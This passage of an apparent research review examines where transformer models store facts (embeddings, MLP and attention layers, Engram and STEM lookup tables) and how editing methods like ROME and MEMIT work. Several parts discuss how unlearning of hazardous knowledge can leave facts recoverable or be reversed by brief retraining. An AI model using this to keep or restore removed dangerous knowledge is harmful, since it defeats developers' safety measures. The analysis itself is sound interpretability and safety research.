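| Average embedding of the name's tokens | 4.1% | 11.5% |
| Embedding of the name's best-scoring token | 19.3% | 28.6% |
| Subject's last token, upper layers | nearly 50% | nearly 50% |

The embeddings evidently contain some related words, but the figures for the best token probably overstate how many. A name with four tokens has four chances to score well. GPT-2 XL also uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings, so comparing a token's row with the output table tends to rank the token itself and its variants near the top. For example, "Iron" is likely to appear in Wikipedia's paragraphs about Iron Man, so it would count as an attribute even though it gives no information about him.

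The method can also miss information, since it finds only what resembles the model's output vectors. The probes that Ravfogel and colleagues fitted to Llama-3.1-8B could detect a fact in any direction, and for facts about people they showed a smaller gap between the embeddings and the best layer. The two results involve different models and measures, so we can't combine them into one estimate of the embeddings' share. Both suggest that the embeddings contain useful information and that later layers add to it.

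The experiment that set early MLP layers to zero is more informative about this division than causal tracing, because it leaves the embeddings intact. An 88% reduction from a rate of nearly 50% leaves about 6%, close to the 4.1% for the average embedding in GPT-2 XL, so most of the readable attributes depended on the MLP layers. They may also have depended on the embeddings, if the MLP layers were amplifying weak information there. Setting ten layers to zero is a drastic change, and some of the reduction may have come from giving later layers vectors unlike any in training.

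In another experiment, Geva and colleagues replaced the subject's representation in the later attention layers with its representation from an early stage. This reduced the rate at which attention extracted the answer by up to 50%. The first layer made the biggest difference, as its output was much more useful to later attention than the raw embeddings were.

The first MLP layer complicates the distinction between embeddings and MLP layers. It receives each token's embedding plus what attention has mixed in from nearby tokens. For a single-token name like "France", much of the layer's output may be nearly the same in every text, so the layer works rather like a second embedding row stored in different weights. Editing a middle layer changes neither the original row nor this second version of it.

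### Names that span several tokens

A name such as "Michael Jordan" requires more processing, because neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies the basketball player. In 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how Pythia-2.8B handles such names, using prompts like "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football.

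The team removed parts of the network until they had the smallest version that could still do the task. For names with two tokens, the first two attention layers copied the embedding of the first name to the position of the surname and added it to the embedding there. Five early MLP layers then processed the sum, and a linear probe could read the sport from the result. This reduced network identified the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes. Attention beyond the first two layers made little difference to identifying the sport at the surname, but the full model needed later heads to carry the sport to the end of the prompt.

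A probe could read the sport to some extent even from the token embeddings, and the sport became steadily easier to read from one MLP layer to the next. Some surnames belong mainly to one famous athlete, so their embeddings may already contain the sport. A name's likely cultural origin offers a weaker clue. These results count against the hypothesis that the first few of the five MLP layers turned each name into an arbitrary code, unlike the code for any other name, and that later layers looked up the sport for each code. In that case, the probe should have failed on the vectors in between.

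The team couldn't trace the lookup to particular neurons or to any single layer. They had only 1,500 facts to explain the behaviour of five layers with about 10,000 neurons each, so they may have missed a clearer structure. They also doubted that there was much structure to find. Knowing one athlete's sport is little help in predicting another's, so they saw no reason for training to arrange these facts neatly.

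They suggested treating the early layers as a "multi-token embedding", a lookup table with an entry for each known name instead of each token. This table is in the MLP weights, and the token embeddings supply its keys. Changing the token embedding for "Jordan" would disrupt the key for the basketball player and for everything else with that name. So if a pathogen's name has several tokens, a method that changes only token embeddings may have trouble removing what a model knows about it without damaging other words.

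### Several contributions to one answer

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found four separate mechanisms that each add something to the answer, and any one of them may be too weak to produce it alone. Cutting one path may therefore not remove a fact, although the three-step account could give the impression that each fact has only one.

One of the paper's prompts is "The Colosseum is in the country of". Suppose, with invented numbers, one mechanism responds to the Colosseum and adds 3 points each to "Rome" and "Italy", while another responds to "country" and adds 3 points each to "Italy" and "France". "Italy" then has the highest total, 6 points, although each mechanism alone scores it no higher than another answer. Real models contain attention heads that act regardless of the question, including some that extract an athlete's sport when the prompt asks about something else.

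This helps to explain why restoring one vector in causal tracing recovers only part of the answer's probability. It also means that a single intervention is a poor guide to how much a component stores. If several mechanisms support "Italy", removing one may leave the answer unchanged, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the removed mechanism contained nothing relevant. An unlearning method could make another word more likely than "Italy" by weakening one contribution, and a little further training might reverse the result.

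In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also found several paths at the level of neurons. They looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the residual stream, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the paths were interpretable even though no single neuron contained the answer.

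One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It is hard to say that this neuron stores either fact, because it helps produce a word that both answers contain, and other parts of the network have to determine when that word is appropriate. Deleting the neuron to remove knowledge of the program could also affect the answer about the Gospel.

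Differences in method, more than in the models studied, may explain why Shone and Dunlap had some success understanding individual neurons and the DeepMind team did not. The DeepMind team wanted to know how the weights of early layers turn a name into a sport. Shone and Dunlap interpreted neurons by what each adds to the output, which is easier for a late neuron that promotes a recognizable word. Other recent work also supports using neurons as units of analysis. A common alternative is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits internal vectors into a larger set of components, each meant to represent one concept. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports only a small difference in interpretability between the two. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that describing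 a model's computations takes about as few neurons as autoencoder components.

### Mixture-of-experts models

The tracing experiments above used dense models, in which every token passes through the whole of each MLP layer. Many newer models use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to only a few of the many smaller networks, or experts, that make up an MLP layer. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied the neurons of one such model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

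In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai applied the same limit on added loss to 23 models, six of them mixtures of experts. Within each of four dense families, larger models needed more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

These figures measure text prediction in general. Average loss could rise by only 2.9% even if the model could no longer recall many rare facts, because few tokens in ordinary text depend on any one of them. Embeddings might also affect recall through the router, which chooses experts using the token's current vector. That vector includes the embedding, so changing a token's embedding row might send the token to experts that don't hold the fact, even though the original expert still does. A developer who edits one expert might miss copies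 of the fact in others that the test prompts never reach. Tracing the same facts through several differently worded prompts would show how often this happens.

### Where the accounts disagree

The studies of GPT-type models agree that early and middle MLP layers build up information at the subject's last token, and that attention later moves some of it to the end of the prompt. They differ on where the decisive step occurs and how much attention contributes, and some of these differences result from how the experiments were done.

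*Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2, but added the noise to the relation instead of the subject. The most important position was the last token of the relation, where MLP layers were active from the early layers to beyond the middle of the network. Taken alone, this result would suggest that recall happens somewhere quite different from where Meng and colleagues had found it.

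However, this result depends largely on where the noise is added. In "Marco Reus is a citizen of", the subject comes before the relation. Tokens can attend only to earlier positions and their own, so noise in "is a citizen of" cannot change any vector at "Marco Reus". Restoring those vectors therefore has no effect, however much information about the footballer they contain. The last relation token is also the last token of the prompt, where any model has to form its answer. The experiment shows that MLP layers process the relation as well as the subject, which matters for editing, but it doesn't contradict the earlier finding about the subject's last token.

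Methods also differ in what they count as a contribution. Restoring an MLP output measures how much it can repair a damaged run, while setting it to zero measures how much an otherwise normal run depends on it. Checking whether attention adds a vector that points to "Apple" shows where the answer becomes visible. An MLP layer could supply the information that Beats Music belongs to Apple, and an attention head could be the first component to make "Apple" the top token. Both would be necessary for the answer, but this check would credit only attention.

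Other differences probably come from the models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) applied the same interventions to several model families. It confirmed that early MLP layers are important in GPT-type models, but found that the earliest attention layers mattered more than the MLP layers in Qwen-based models. Because the procedure was the same, the difference most likely reflects how these models learned to recall facts.

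It is less clear whether the Qwen-based models store facts in their attention weights, because early attention also joins the tokens of a name, as it did for the athletes in Pythia. Disrupting it could stop a model from recognizing "Michael Jordan" even if every fact about him were in the MLP layers. Comparing such names with subjects like "France", which are a single token and need no joining, would help separate the two roles. If early attention mattered just as much for single-token subjects, it would more likely be contributing the facts themselves, drawing on embeddings that few other layers had yet changed. Unlearning methods designed around the MLP layers of GPT-type models could then miss much of what a Qwen model uses to recall a fact.

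## Training experiments that control which weights can hold facts

Tracing a finished model often doesn't show whether a component stores a fact or only helps the model retrieve it. Researchers who train their own models can instead freeze some of the weights at values that contain no facts and train the rest. Any facts the model learns must then be in the weights that were trained.

### Training only the embeddings

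Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze every attention and MLP layer at its random starting values and trained only the token embeddings, the position embeddings and the unembedding matrix.

These models did surprisingly well on tasks that follow a rule. With two random layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, they scored 100% on four such tasks, including adding ten-digit numbers and finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in a sequence. Wide random layers perform many computations at once, and training found token vectors that confined the model to a small part of that activity where the right computation was already happening. Vectors of only 16 numbers left far fewer computations to choose from, and accuracy on addition modulo 199 fell to 1.3%, while a fully trained model of that size still reached 97.2%.

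No rule produces facts, so to test memorization, Zhong and Andreas assigned a random answer to each of the 262,144 pairs of numbers from 1 to 512. For example, (37, 402) might give 118. Each answer is one of 512 equally likely numbers, so storing it takes $\log_2 512 = 9$ bits. Both models in this test had two layers and vectors of 128 numbers.

| Weights trained | Trainable weights | Answers memorized | Bits stored | Bits per trainable weight |
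|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 659,584 | 80.54% | 1,900,177 | 2.88 |
| Embeddings and unembeddings only | 262,784 | 4.53% | 106,876 | 0.41 |

The second model memorized about 11,900 answers, while guessing would have got about 512 right. So the two tables can store arbitrary associations even when nothing else in the model can learn, though only about a seventh as efficiently as a fully trained model.

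Zhong and Andreas conclude that input embeddings can hold much of a model's knowledge in memorization tasks. Their results support a weaker claim, because they trained both the embedding and unembedding matrices, and some of the answers may be stored in the latter. On the other hand, the test may underestimate how much the embeddings can hold. Each answer depends on two tokens together, and each number comes first in 512 different pairs, so the task resembles recalling facts about "Michael Jordan" more than facts about "France". Random layers are also poor at extracting what an embedding row contains, and trained layers could probably extract more from the same row.

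Ordinary text was harder still. On a collection of simple children's stories, a model with about 10 million trainable weights in its tables predicted text roughly as well as a fully trained model with 0.7 million weights. The model with trainable tables wrote mostly grammatical sentences that made little sense together, and adding more random layers didn't help.

### Freezing the embeddings

The opposite experiment freezes the input embeddings at values without meaning and trains everything else. In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, Bochkov (2025) drew each token as a small picture of its characters, compressed the picture into a vector, and kept it fixed during training. Tokens that look alike get similar vectors, whatever they mean. Models with up to 500 million parameters reached about the same training loss with these frozen vectors as with trainable ones. When Bochkov replaced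 the pictures with random black-and-white noise, a model still learned, but five to ten times more slowly.

The paper also reports that frozen embeddings nearly doubled a model's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU, from 11.37% to 22.29%, and suggests that learning both the form and the meaning of tokens in one table causes interference. But MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, higher than either model. The difference between their scores is therefore not evidence of how many facts either one knew.

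*Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (Bochkov, 2026) simplified the input further by replacing the learned table with fixed codes. Each of the 65,536 tokens was represented by its number in the vocabulary, written as 16 binary digits and repeated to fill a vector of 1,024 places. Over three training runs on about 17 billion tokens, the average perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, was 2.36 with these codes and 2.44 with a learned table. The runs varied by more than that difference, so the result is best read as a tie.

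The tie did not hold at a larger scale. In *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, Bochkov (2026) trained five models of 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. One had a learned embedding table, and four used variants of the fixed codes. The table below gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Learned table | Fixed codes (four models) |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 57.79 | 51.44–53.34 |
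| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 47.72 | 42.29–44.52 |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 66.04 | 60.73–64.39 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 37.63 | 34.04–36.09 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 72.69 | 70.46–71.49 |

One of the four fixed-code models had an extra layer, which replaced about two thirds of the parameters lost by removing the learned table. It still scored lower than the learned-table model on all five tests, so the smaller parameter count probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Each model was trained only once, though, so differences of a point or two could be luck.

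In the fixed-code models, the input vector for "France" only identifies a position in the vocabulary. Any facts these models learned about France must be in the attention and MLP layers or in the output table, which remained trainable. A model can therefore score well above chance on school science questions without storing facts in its input embeddings. It is much less clear how many facts a model loses when its input embeddings can't store any, because all five models scored close to chance on MMLU.

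These experiments also do not show what an ordinary embedding table contains. Training can put information in the table when its weights can change, and probes of ordinary embeddings suggest that it does. The learned table's advantage may come from that information, or from input vectors that are easier for the first layers to use.

### How a weight matrix stores facts

If the input vectors are fixed, the facts must be stored in the matrices that process them. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) worked out how many facts a matrix $W$ can store when used as an associative memory, a sum with one term per fact. Each term returns the vector for its fact's answer, scaled by the overlap between the input and the vector for the fact's subject.

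Two facts are enough to see how this works. Suppose that vectors have only two numbers, with France = (1, 0), Japan = (0.6, 0.8), Paris = (1, 0) and Tokyo = (0, 1). Multiplying $W$ by the vector for France gives

$$W e_{\text{France}} = (1 \times \text{Paris}) + (0.6 \times \text{Tokyo}) = (1,\ 0.6)$$

The 0.6 is the overlap between the vectors for France and Japan. Comparing the result with each answer gives Paris a score of 1 and Tokyo a score of 0.6, so the matrix returns the right capital with a margin of 0.4. Every further fact whose subject vector overlaps with France's adds interference.

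In a space with thousands of dimensions, random vectors are almost at right angles, and the small overlaps largely cancel. Nichani and colleagues proved that a $d \times d$ matrix can then store close to $d^2$ facts, up to logarithmic factors. This capacity requires tolerating a little interference, because only $d$ subject vectors can be exactly at right angles to one another.

An MLP layer can reduce the interference. The construction by Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, has the form

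$$\text{MLP}(x) = B\,(Ax \odot Gx)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number. It takes three steps to build:

1. Fill the matrices $A$ and $G$ with random numbers.
2. For each subject vector $k_i$, compute the pattern $\phi_i = Ak_i \odot Gk_i$.
3. Store each answer $v_i$ under its subject's pattern by setting $B = \sum_i v_i\,\phi_i^{T}$.

Apart from a constant factor and some random error, the layer then returns

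$$\text{MLP}(x) \approx \sum_i (k_i \cdot x)^2\, v_i$$

The overlap between subjects is now squared, so in the example Tokyo's score falls from 0.6 to 0.36 and the margin for Paris grows from 0.4 to 0.64.

With the same numbers, a small change can hide a fact or bring it back. If an unlearning method shrinks the entry for Paris to 30% of its strength, Paris scores 0.3 and Tokyo 0.36, so the model names Tokyo. Strengthening the entry from 30% to 40% makes the model name Paris again.

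Inside a transformer, the margin has to be well above zero even for a fact that nobody has tried to remove, because attention passes the MLP layer an imperfect version of the subject's vector, mixed with traces of other tokens. When Garcia and colleagues inserted fact-storing MLP layers into a small transformer, it answered reliably only once the margins were large enough to tolerate this noise.

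### How the embeddings affect capacity

The construction reaches the best possible rate, $F \log F$, when subject and answer vectors point in random directions. For any other arrangement, Garcia and colleagues add a factor that depends on the geometry. The number of parameters $N$ then grows as

$$N \propto \left(\frac{C_{\text{subject}} \cdot C_{\text{answer}} \cdot C_{\text{mix}}}{S}\right)^{2} F \log F$$

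$C_{\text{subject}}$ grows as the subjects' vectors get closer together, and $C_{\text{answer}}$ grows as the answers' vectors do. $C_{\text{mix}}$ is large when the facts that a query wrongly activates also have the answers that are easiest to confuse. $S$ measures the strength of the correct signal. Because the $C$ terms are squared, doubling any one of them quadruples the number of parameters.

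Capital cities are a natural example of answers whose vectors are crowded together. If the vectors for Paris and Tokyo overlapped by 0.5 instead of being at right angles, the margin in the example would fall from 0.64 to 0.32. Learned embeddings tend to put similar things near each other, which helps a model generalize from one country to another. But the formula suggests that this similarity also makes it harder to store facts that differ between countries.

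The theory describes what weights can store, not necessarily what they store after training. Nichani and colleagues also proved that a one-layer transformer can recall every fact in an artificial dataset if it has either enough attention weights or enough MLP weights, so the facts don't have to be in the MLP layer. In a simplified model of training, they found that the network first learned which answers suited the relation, and only later which one belonged to the subject. When asked for the capital of France at the earlier stage, it would name some capital, but not reliably Paris.

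Garcia and colleagues used their approach to build a model with facts in a known location. They put facts about which author wrote which book into a frozen MLP layer, then trained a one-layer transformer around it. To edit the facts, they trained a new MLP layer on the revised list and swapped it in. With 10% of the facts changed, the swap scored 0.999 on a combined measure of whether edits worked, carried over to rephrased prompts and left other facts unchanged, compared with 0.550 for the best existing editing method. The model's predictions of other text were barely worse. This shows that replacing an MLP layer works well if the facts are stored only there, which is not guaranteed in large models.

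### When the embeddings are free to move

Both theories treat the embeddings as fixed. Embeddings that are free to move can store links in their own geometry, as they did in the graph experiments by Noroozizadeh and colleagues. But a single distance cannot distinguish one relation from another. And if both words use the same table, the score from France to Paris is the same as the score from Paris to France. A large model could get around these limits with a mixed arrangement:

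$$f(u, r)[v] = \Phi(u)^{T}\, W_r\, \Phi(v)$$

In one possible arrangement, each relation $r$, such as "capital of", has its own matrix $W_r$, which all countries share, and the details about each country are in its row $\Phi(u)$. Damaging the matrix for "capital of" would then disrupt capitals in general, while changing the row for "France" would mostly affect France. This arrangement would also explain why a linear probe trained on some countries can work on others. However, a shared matrix could equally contain separate entries for individual countries.

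### How much one row could hold

Measurements of memorization give a rough estimate of the most an embedding row can store. According to Zhong and Andreas, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured roughly two bits per parameter in fully trained transformers. Zhong and Andreas's own fully trained model stored somewhat more, but their model with frozen layers stored only 0.41 bits per parameter, which gives a lower rate for the embedding tables. The following figures apply both rates to the two models in which Suslik and colleagues tested erasure.

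| Part of the model | Weights | At 0.41 bits per weight | At 2 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, one row | 2,304 | 945 bits | 4,608 bits |
| Gemma-2-2B, embedding table | 590 million | 0.24 billion bits | 1.2 billion bits |
| Gemma-2-2B, whole model | 2.61 billion | – | 5.2 billion bits |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one row | 4,096 | 1,679 bits | 8,192 bits |
| Llama-3.1-8B, input table | 525 million | 0.22 billion bits | 1.05 billion bits |
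| Llama-3.1-8B, whole model | 8 billion | – | 16 billion bits |

At two bits per weight, a row in Gemma can hold 576 bytes, or about a hundred words of uncompressed English. If each fact takes 9 bits, as in the memorization test, a row can hold around 500 facts, or about 100 at the lower rate. Twenty rows, perhaps enough for the most distinctive names in a series of novels, would hold 11.5 kilobytes at most. That is plenty of space to record how the characters are related, but far too little for the text of the novels.

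The real amount is probably well below these figures. A row also encodes the word's grammar, spelling and ordinary meaning, and Gemma uses the same row to compute its output. The rate of two bits is an average over whole networks trained to memorize, and it may not apply to the embedding table alone. Many rows belong to rare tokens that training seldom updates. A single important row might hold more than the average, so the estimate gives a rough scale, not a strict limit.

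Counting facts is even less certain than counting bits, because real facts are often predictable from one another. Once a row encodes that a word names a country in western Europe, encoding the country's currency takes few extra bits. Many facts could therefore be readable from a row that stores few bits, and these would tend to be the easiest to guess.

### Engram: rows for whole phrases

Some recent models have far more room for this kind of storage, because their designers gave them large extra tables. In January 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University introduced one such design, called Engram. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, argue that ordinary transformers waste their early layers on piecing together familiar names, which a table could supply directly. An ordinary embedding row belongs to one token, but an Engram row belongs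 to a short sequence of tokens. At each position, the lookup works as follows:

1. The model treats variants such as "Apple" and "apple" as the same token.
2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens of the text so far.
3. For each of these phrases, eight fixed formulas, called hash functions, each pick one row from a separate table. Two phrases may share a row in one table but are unlikely to share all eight.
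4. It joins the selected rows into one vector $e_t$ and decides how much of it to use.

The last step depends on the residual stream $h_t$, which by then contains information from the surrounding text:

$$\alpha_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{norm}(h_t) \cdot \text{norm}(W_K e_t)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = \alpha_t\, W_V e_t$$

The function $\sigma$ gives a number between 0 and 1, so $\alpha_t$ acts as a gate that can nearly close when the rows don't suit the context. In examples from the trained model, the gate opened at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and fixed phrases such as "By the way".

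Cheng and colleagues compared tables with other ways of using parameters by training two mixture-of-experts models, each with 26.7 billion parameters, on the same 262 billion tokens. One used nearly all its spare capacity for experts. The other dropped 17 of its 72 selectable experts per layer to make room for Engram tables totaling 5.7 billion parameters.

| Test | Without Engram | With Engram |
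|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts about entities, many obscure) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| MMLU | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 50.9 | 55.9 |

The tables improved reasoning more than they improved scores on TriviaQA and PopQA, which test factual recall. This suggests that the tables did not work mainly as an extra store of facts. They could also replace experts only up to a point. In smaller models, results were best when the tables got about 20–25% of the spare capacity, and worsened as their share grew beyond that.

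### Switching the tables off

Cheng and colleagues then set the output of the Engram tables to zero in the finished model. The model kept 29–44% of its score on tests of factual knowledge, with the lowest result on TriviaQA, and 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text provided. They conclude that the tables are the model's main store of factual knowledge.

A simpler explanation could account for much of the same result. Suppose the tables recognize "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one person, and the experts contain the facts about her. Switching off the tables would make the model fail questions about her even though the experts still had every fact. Reading comprehension would suffer less, because the model can copy answers from the text without recognizing her name.

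Other results in the paper fit this explanation. The internal vectors at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the comparison model, as if the lookup had replaced several layers of work on recognizing names. The comparison model, which has no tables, scored nearly as well on TriviaQA, so the rest of the network can evidently store such facts when training requires it to. Cheng and colleagues note that the Engram model's other layers had never had to work without the tables, which may explain some of the drop in performance without them. A fairer test would be to retrain those layers briefly on text unrelated to the questions and then check which facts came back.

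The tables probably store some facts as well as acting as keys. Their rows are long, training could adjust them freely, and a row for a three-token name is a much better place to store a person's details than a row for the token "Men". The switch-off test cannot measure what proportion of the facts the tables hold. If anything, it shows how easily a model can lose access to most of its stored facts when one component fails.

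Engram has since been added to much larger models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion Engram parameters in two modules, where each table has about 16 million rows. The model also looks up sequences of four tokens. If its tokenizer split the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea into four tokens, the model would look up a set of rows for his full name, which an ordinary embedding table doesn't have. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) describes the same kind of memory in a Qwen model.

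An unlearning method that changes only the MLP layers would leave all these rows unchanged. One that trains the whole model might learn to close the gate for a hazardous topic. The model would then stop using the rows, but their contents would remain. A developer could delete the rows, since fixed formulas give their addresses, but would have to list every phrase that leads to the topic. Deletion would also harm the model's handling of some unrelated phrases, because unrelated phrases can share a row.

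### A table in every layer

Another approach gives each token one embedding row in each of many layers. Google's Gemma 3n models have such per-layer embeddings. According to *STEM* (Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues, 2026), each row in the 4-billion-class version has 256 numbers and feeds a small block that works alongside the usual MLP layer, whose internal width is 16,384.

STEM, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Meta developed, goes further and replaces part of the MLP layer with a table. Many current models use an MLP layer of the form

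$$y = W_d\,\big(\text{SiLU}(W_g x) \odot W_u x\big)$$

where SiLU is a function that damps negative numbers. STEM removes the matrix $W_u$ and looks up a row for the current token $t$ instead:

$$y = W_d\,\big(\text{SiLU}(W_g x) \odot U[t]\big)$$

The row $U[t]$ is the same in every text, but the factor it multiplies depends on the context. When Sadhukhan and colleagues used a table for that factor, their small model did slightly worse than an ordinary one, probably because the layer had lost its main way of adapting to context.

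Putting tables in a third of the layers increased the larger model's total size from 1.5 billion to 6.75 billion parameters, although it used slightly fewer parameters for each token. Its average score on eight tests rose only from 55.8% to 56.6%. Results on knowledge were mixed. Its score on a test of elementary science facts rose from 39.8% to 45.9%, but its ARC-Easy score fell by a point. After further training, it scored 32.4% on MMLU, compared with 29.9% for the ordinary model.

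### What swapping rows changes

The tables allow edits that swap one token's row for another's. Sadhukhan and colleagues gave a model a prompt that named Spain and asked for its capital. In each STEM layer, they used the row for "Germany" instead of the row for "Spain", but they left the text and the ordinary embedding of "Spain" unchanged. The model then wrote about Berlin.

Swapping names of different lengths required workarounds. Padding or repeating the rows for "Czech Republic" to replace those for "United States of America" made the model describe Prague. Replacing the rows for "United States" with those for "California" produced Sacramento. Even giving every token of the original name the average of the new name's rows often worked. These are individual demonstrations, so they show that such swaps can work but not how often they fail.

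The swaps that Sadhukhan and colleagues see as a sign of how much factual knowledge is in the rows would work the same way if the rows were only keys. In one of Bochkov's models, for example, the input for "Spain" is a fixed code with no facts in it. Replacing that code with the one for "Germany" would be the same as changing the word in the prompt, so a model that knew Germany's capital would answer "Berlin" even though the code contained nothing about Germany.

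The STEM swaps show that the rows influence which country the model treats as the subject, strongly enough to override the ordinary embedding. Swapping rows is a useful form of control but a poor way to edit a single fact. If a developer permanently copied Germany's rows over Spain's, the model would probably also give Spain the wrong language, neighbours and head of government.

A better test of whether the rows contain separate facts would be to change only one fact. Researchers could look for an adjustment to Spain's rows that makes the model name Barcelona as the capital but still give the right language and currency, then apply the same adjustment to other countries' rows. If their capitals also shifted consistently, the rows would probably encode the capital in a form that later layers read. If the adjustment worked only for Spain, the effect might just come from a quirk in how later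 layers use Spain's rows as a key.

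## What editing experiments show about where facts are

Swapping STEM rows changed a model's answer but did not show whether the rows contained the fact. Edits to MLP layers have the same problem, although researchers have often treated a successful edit as confirmation of where a fact is stored. Meng and colleagues used ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test their conclusion from causal tracing that a middle MLP layer stores facts about a subject. If it does, rewriting that layer should change one fact and leave others alone. ROME usually does this, but its success is weaker evidence of where the original fact was stored than it appears.

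### How ROME changes a fact

ROME changes only an MLP layer's output matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$, written $W$ below. As before, a key $k$ is a pattern of activity across the layer's neurons, and $W$ turns it into a value $v$. To change France's capital from Paris to Lyon, ROME takes three steps:

1. Choose a key. The model reads "France" after 50 short random openings. The average pattern of activity at the subject's last token becomes the key $k_*$.
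2. Choose a value. A numerical search finds a vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Lyon" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "France is a", so that France remains a country.
3. Change $W$ so that it turns $k_*$ into $v_*$ and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution. Let $K$ and $V$ be matrices whose columns are the existing keys and values, and assume that training left $W$ as the best least-squares fit between them. Then

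$$W K K^{T} = V K^{T}$$

The new matrix $\hat{W}$ should minimize the same error, but with the constraint that $\hat{W} k_* = v_*$. The standard method for such problems introduces an unknown vector $\Lambda$ and gives

$$\hat{W} K K^{T} = V K^{T} + \Lambda k_*^{T}$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing $C = KK^{T}$ leaves

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T} k_*}$$

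The vector $\Lambda$ is the gap between the new output and the old one, scaled so that the constraint holds exactly. The row $(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}$ determines which inputs trigger the change. Nobody knows all the keys a layer has stored, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text. The change is called "rank-one" because it is the product of one column and one row.

The vectors from the earlier capital-city example show what $C^{-1}$ does. The keys are France = (1, 0) and Japan = (0.6, 0.8), and the values are Paris = (1, 0) and Tokyo = (0, 1). The matrix that stores both capitals exactly is

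$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ 0 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose Lyon is (−1, 0), so the new output minus the old one is (−2, 0). The simplest edit would add this difference multiplied by France's key. France would then give Lyon, but Japan's key overlaps with France's by 0.6, so Japan's output would move from (0, 1) to (−1.2, 1). Lyon would score 1.2 and Tokyo 1, so the model would name Lyon as the capital of Japan.

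ROME instead uses $C^{-1}k_* = (1, -0.75)$, which is at right angles to Japan's key, because $0.6 - 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0$. The edited matrix is

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ 0 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0.75 \\ 0 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

France now gives (−1, 0), which is Lyon. Japan still gives exactly (0, 1) because there are only two keys in two dimensions. With more keys than dimensions, the formula can only keep the total change to the other keys' outputs small.

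Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements for a model to adopt. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the true one for 100% of the original prompts and 96.4% of the reworded ones. For prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not change, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, roughly where causal tracing had found the largest effects. The researchers took this as confirmation that those layers store the facts.

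The second step of the method makes that conclusion doubtful. The search for $v_*$ runs the whole model, with its embeddings, attention heads and other MLP layers in place, so it finds a vector strong enough to outweigh whatever they contribute to "Paris". The edit would work the same way even if the chosen layer had contributed nothing to "Paris".

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT, which changes layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds the vector that the subject's last token should have after layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the missing change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on, until layer 8 supplies the rest. After 10,000 edits, the new answer was more probable than the original one for 98.9% of prompts, compared with 50.2% when ROME was applied once for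 each fact. The vector after layer 8 still includes the subject's original embedding, and MEMIT corrects the total without working out which part of it contained the fact.

### Does tracing show which layer to edit?

If facts are stored in the layers that causal tracing identifies, editing those layers should work best. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J could output correctly. They traced each fact through the MLP layers and used ROME to edit it at nine layers, one at a time. Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit.

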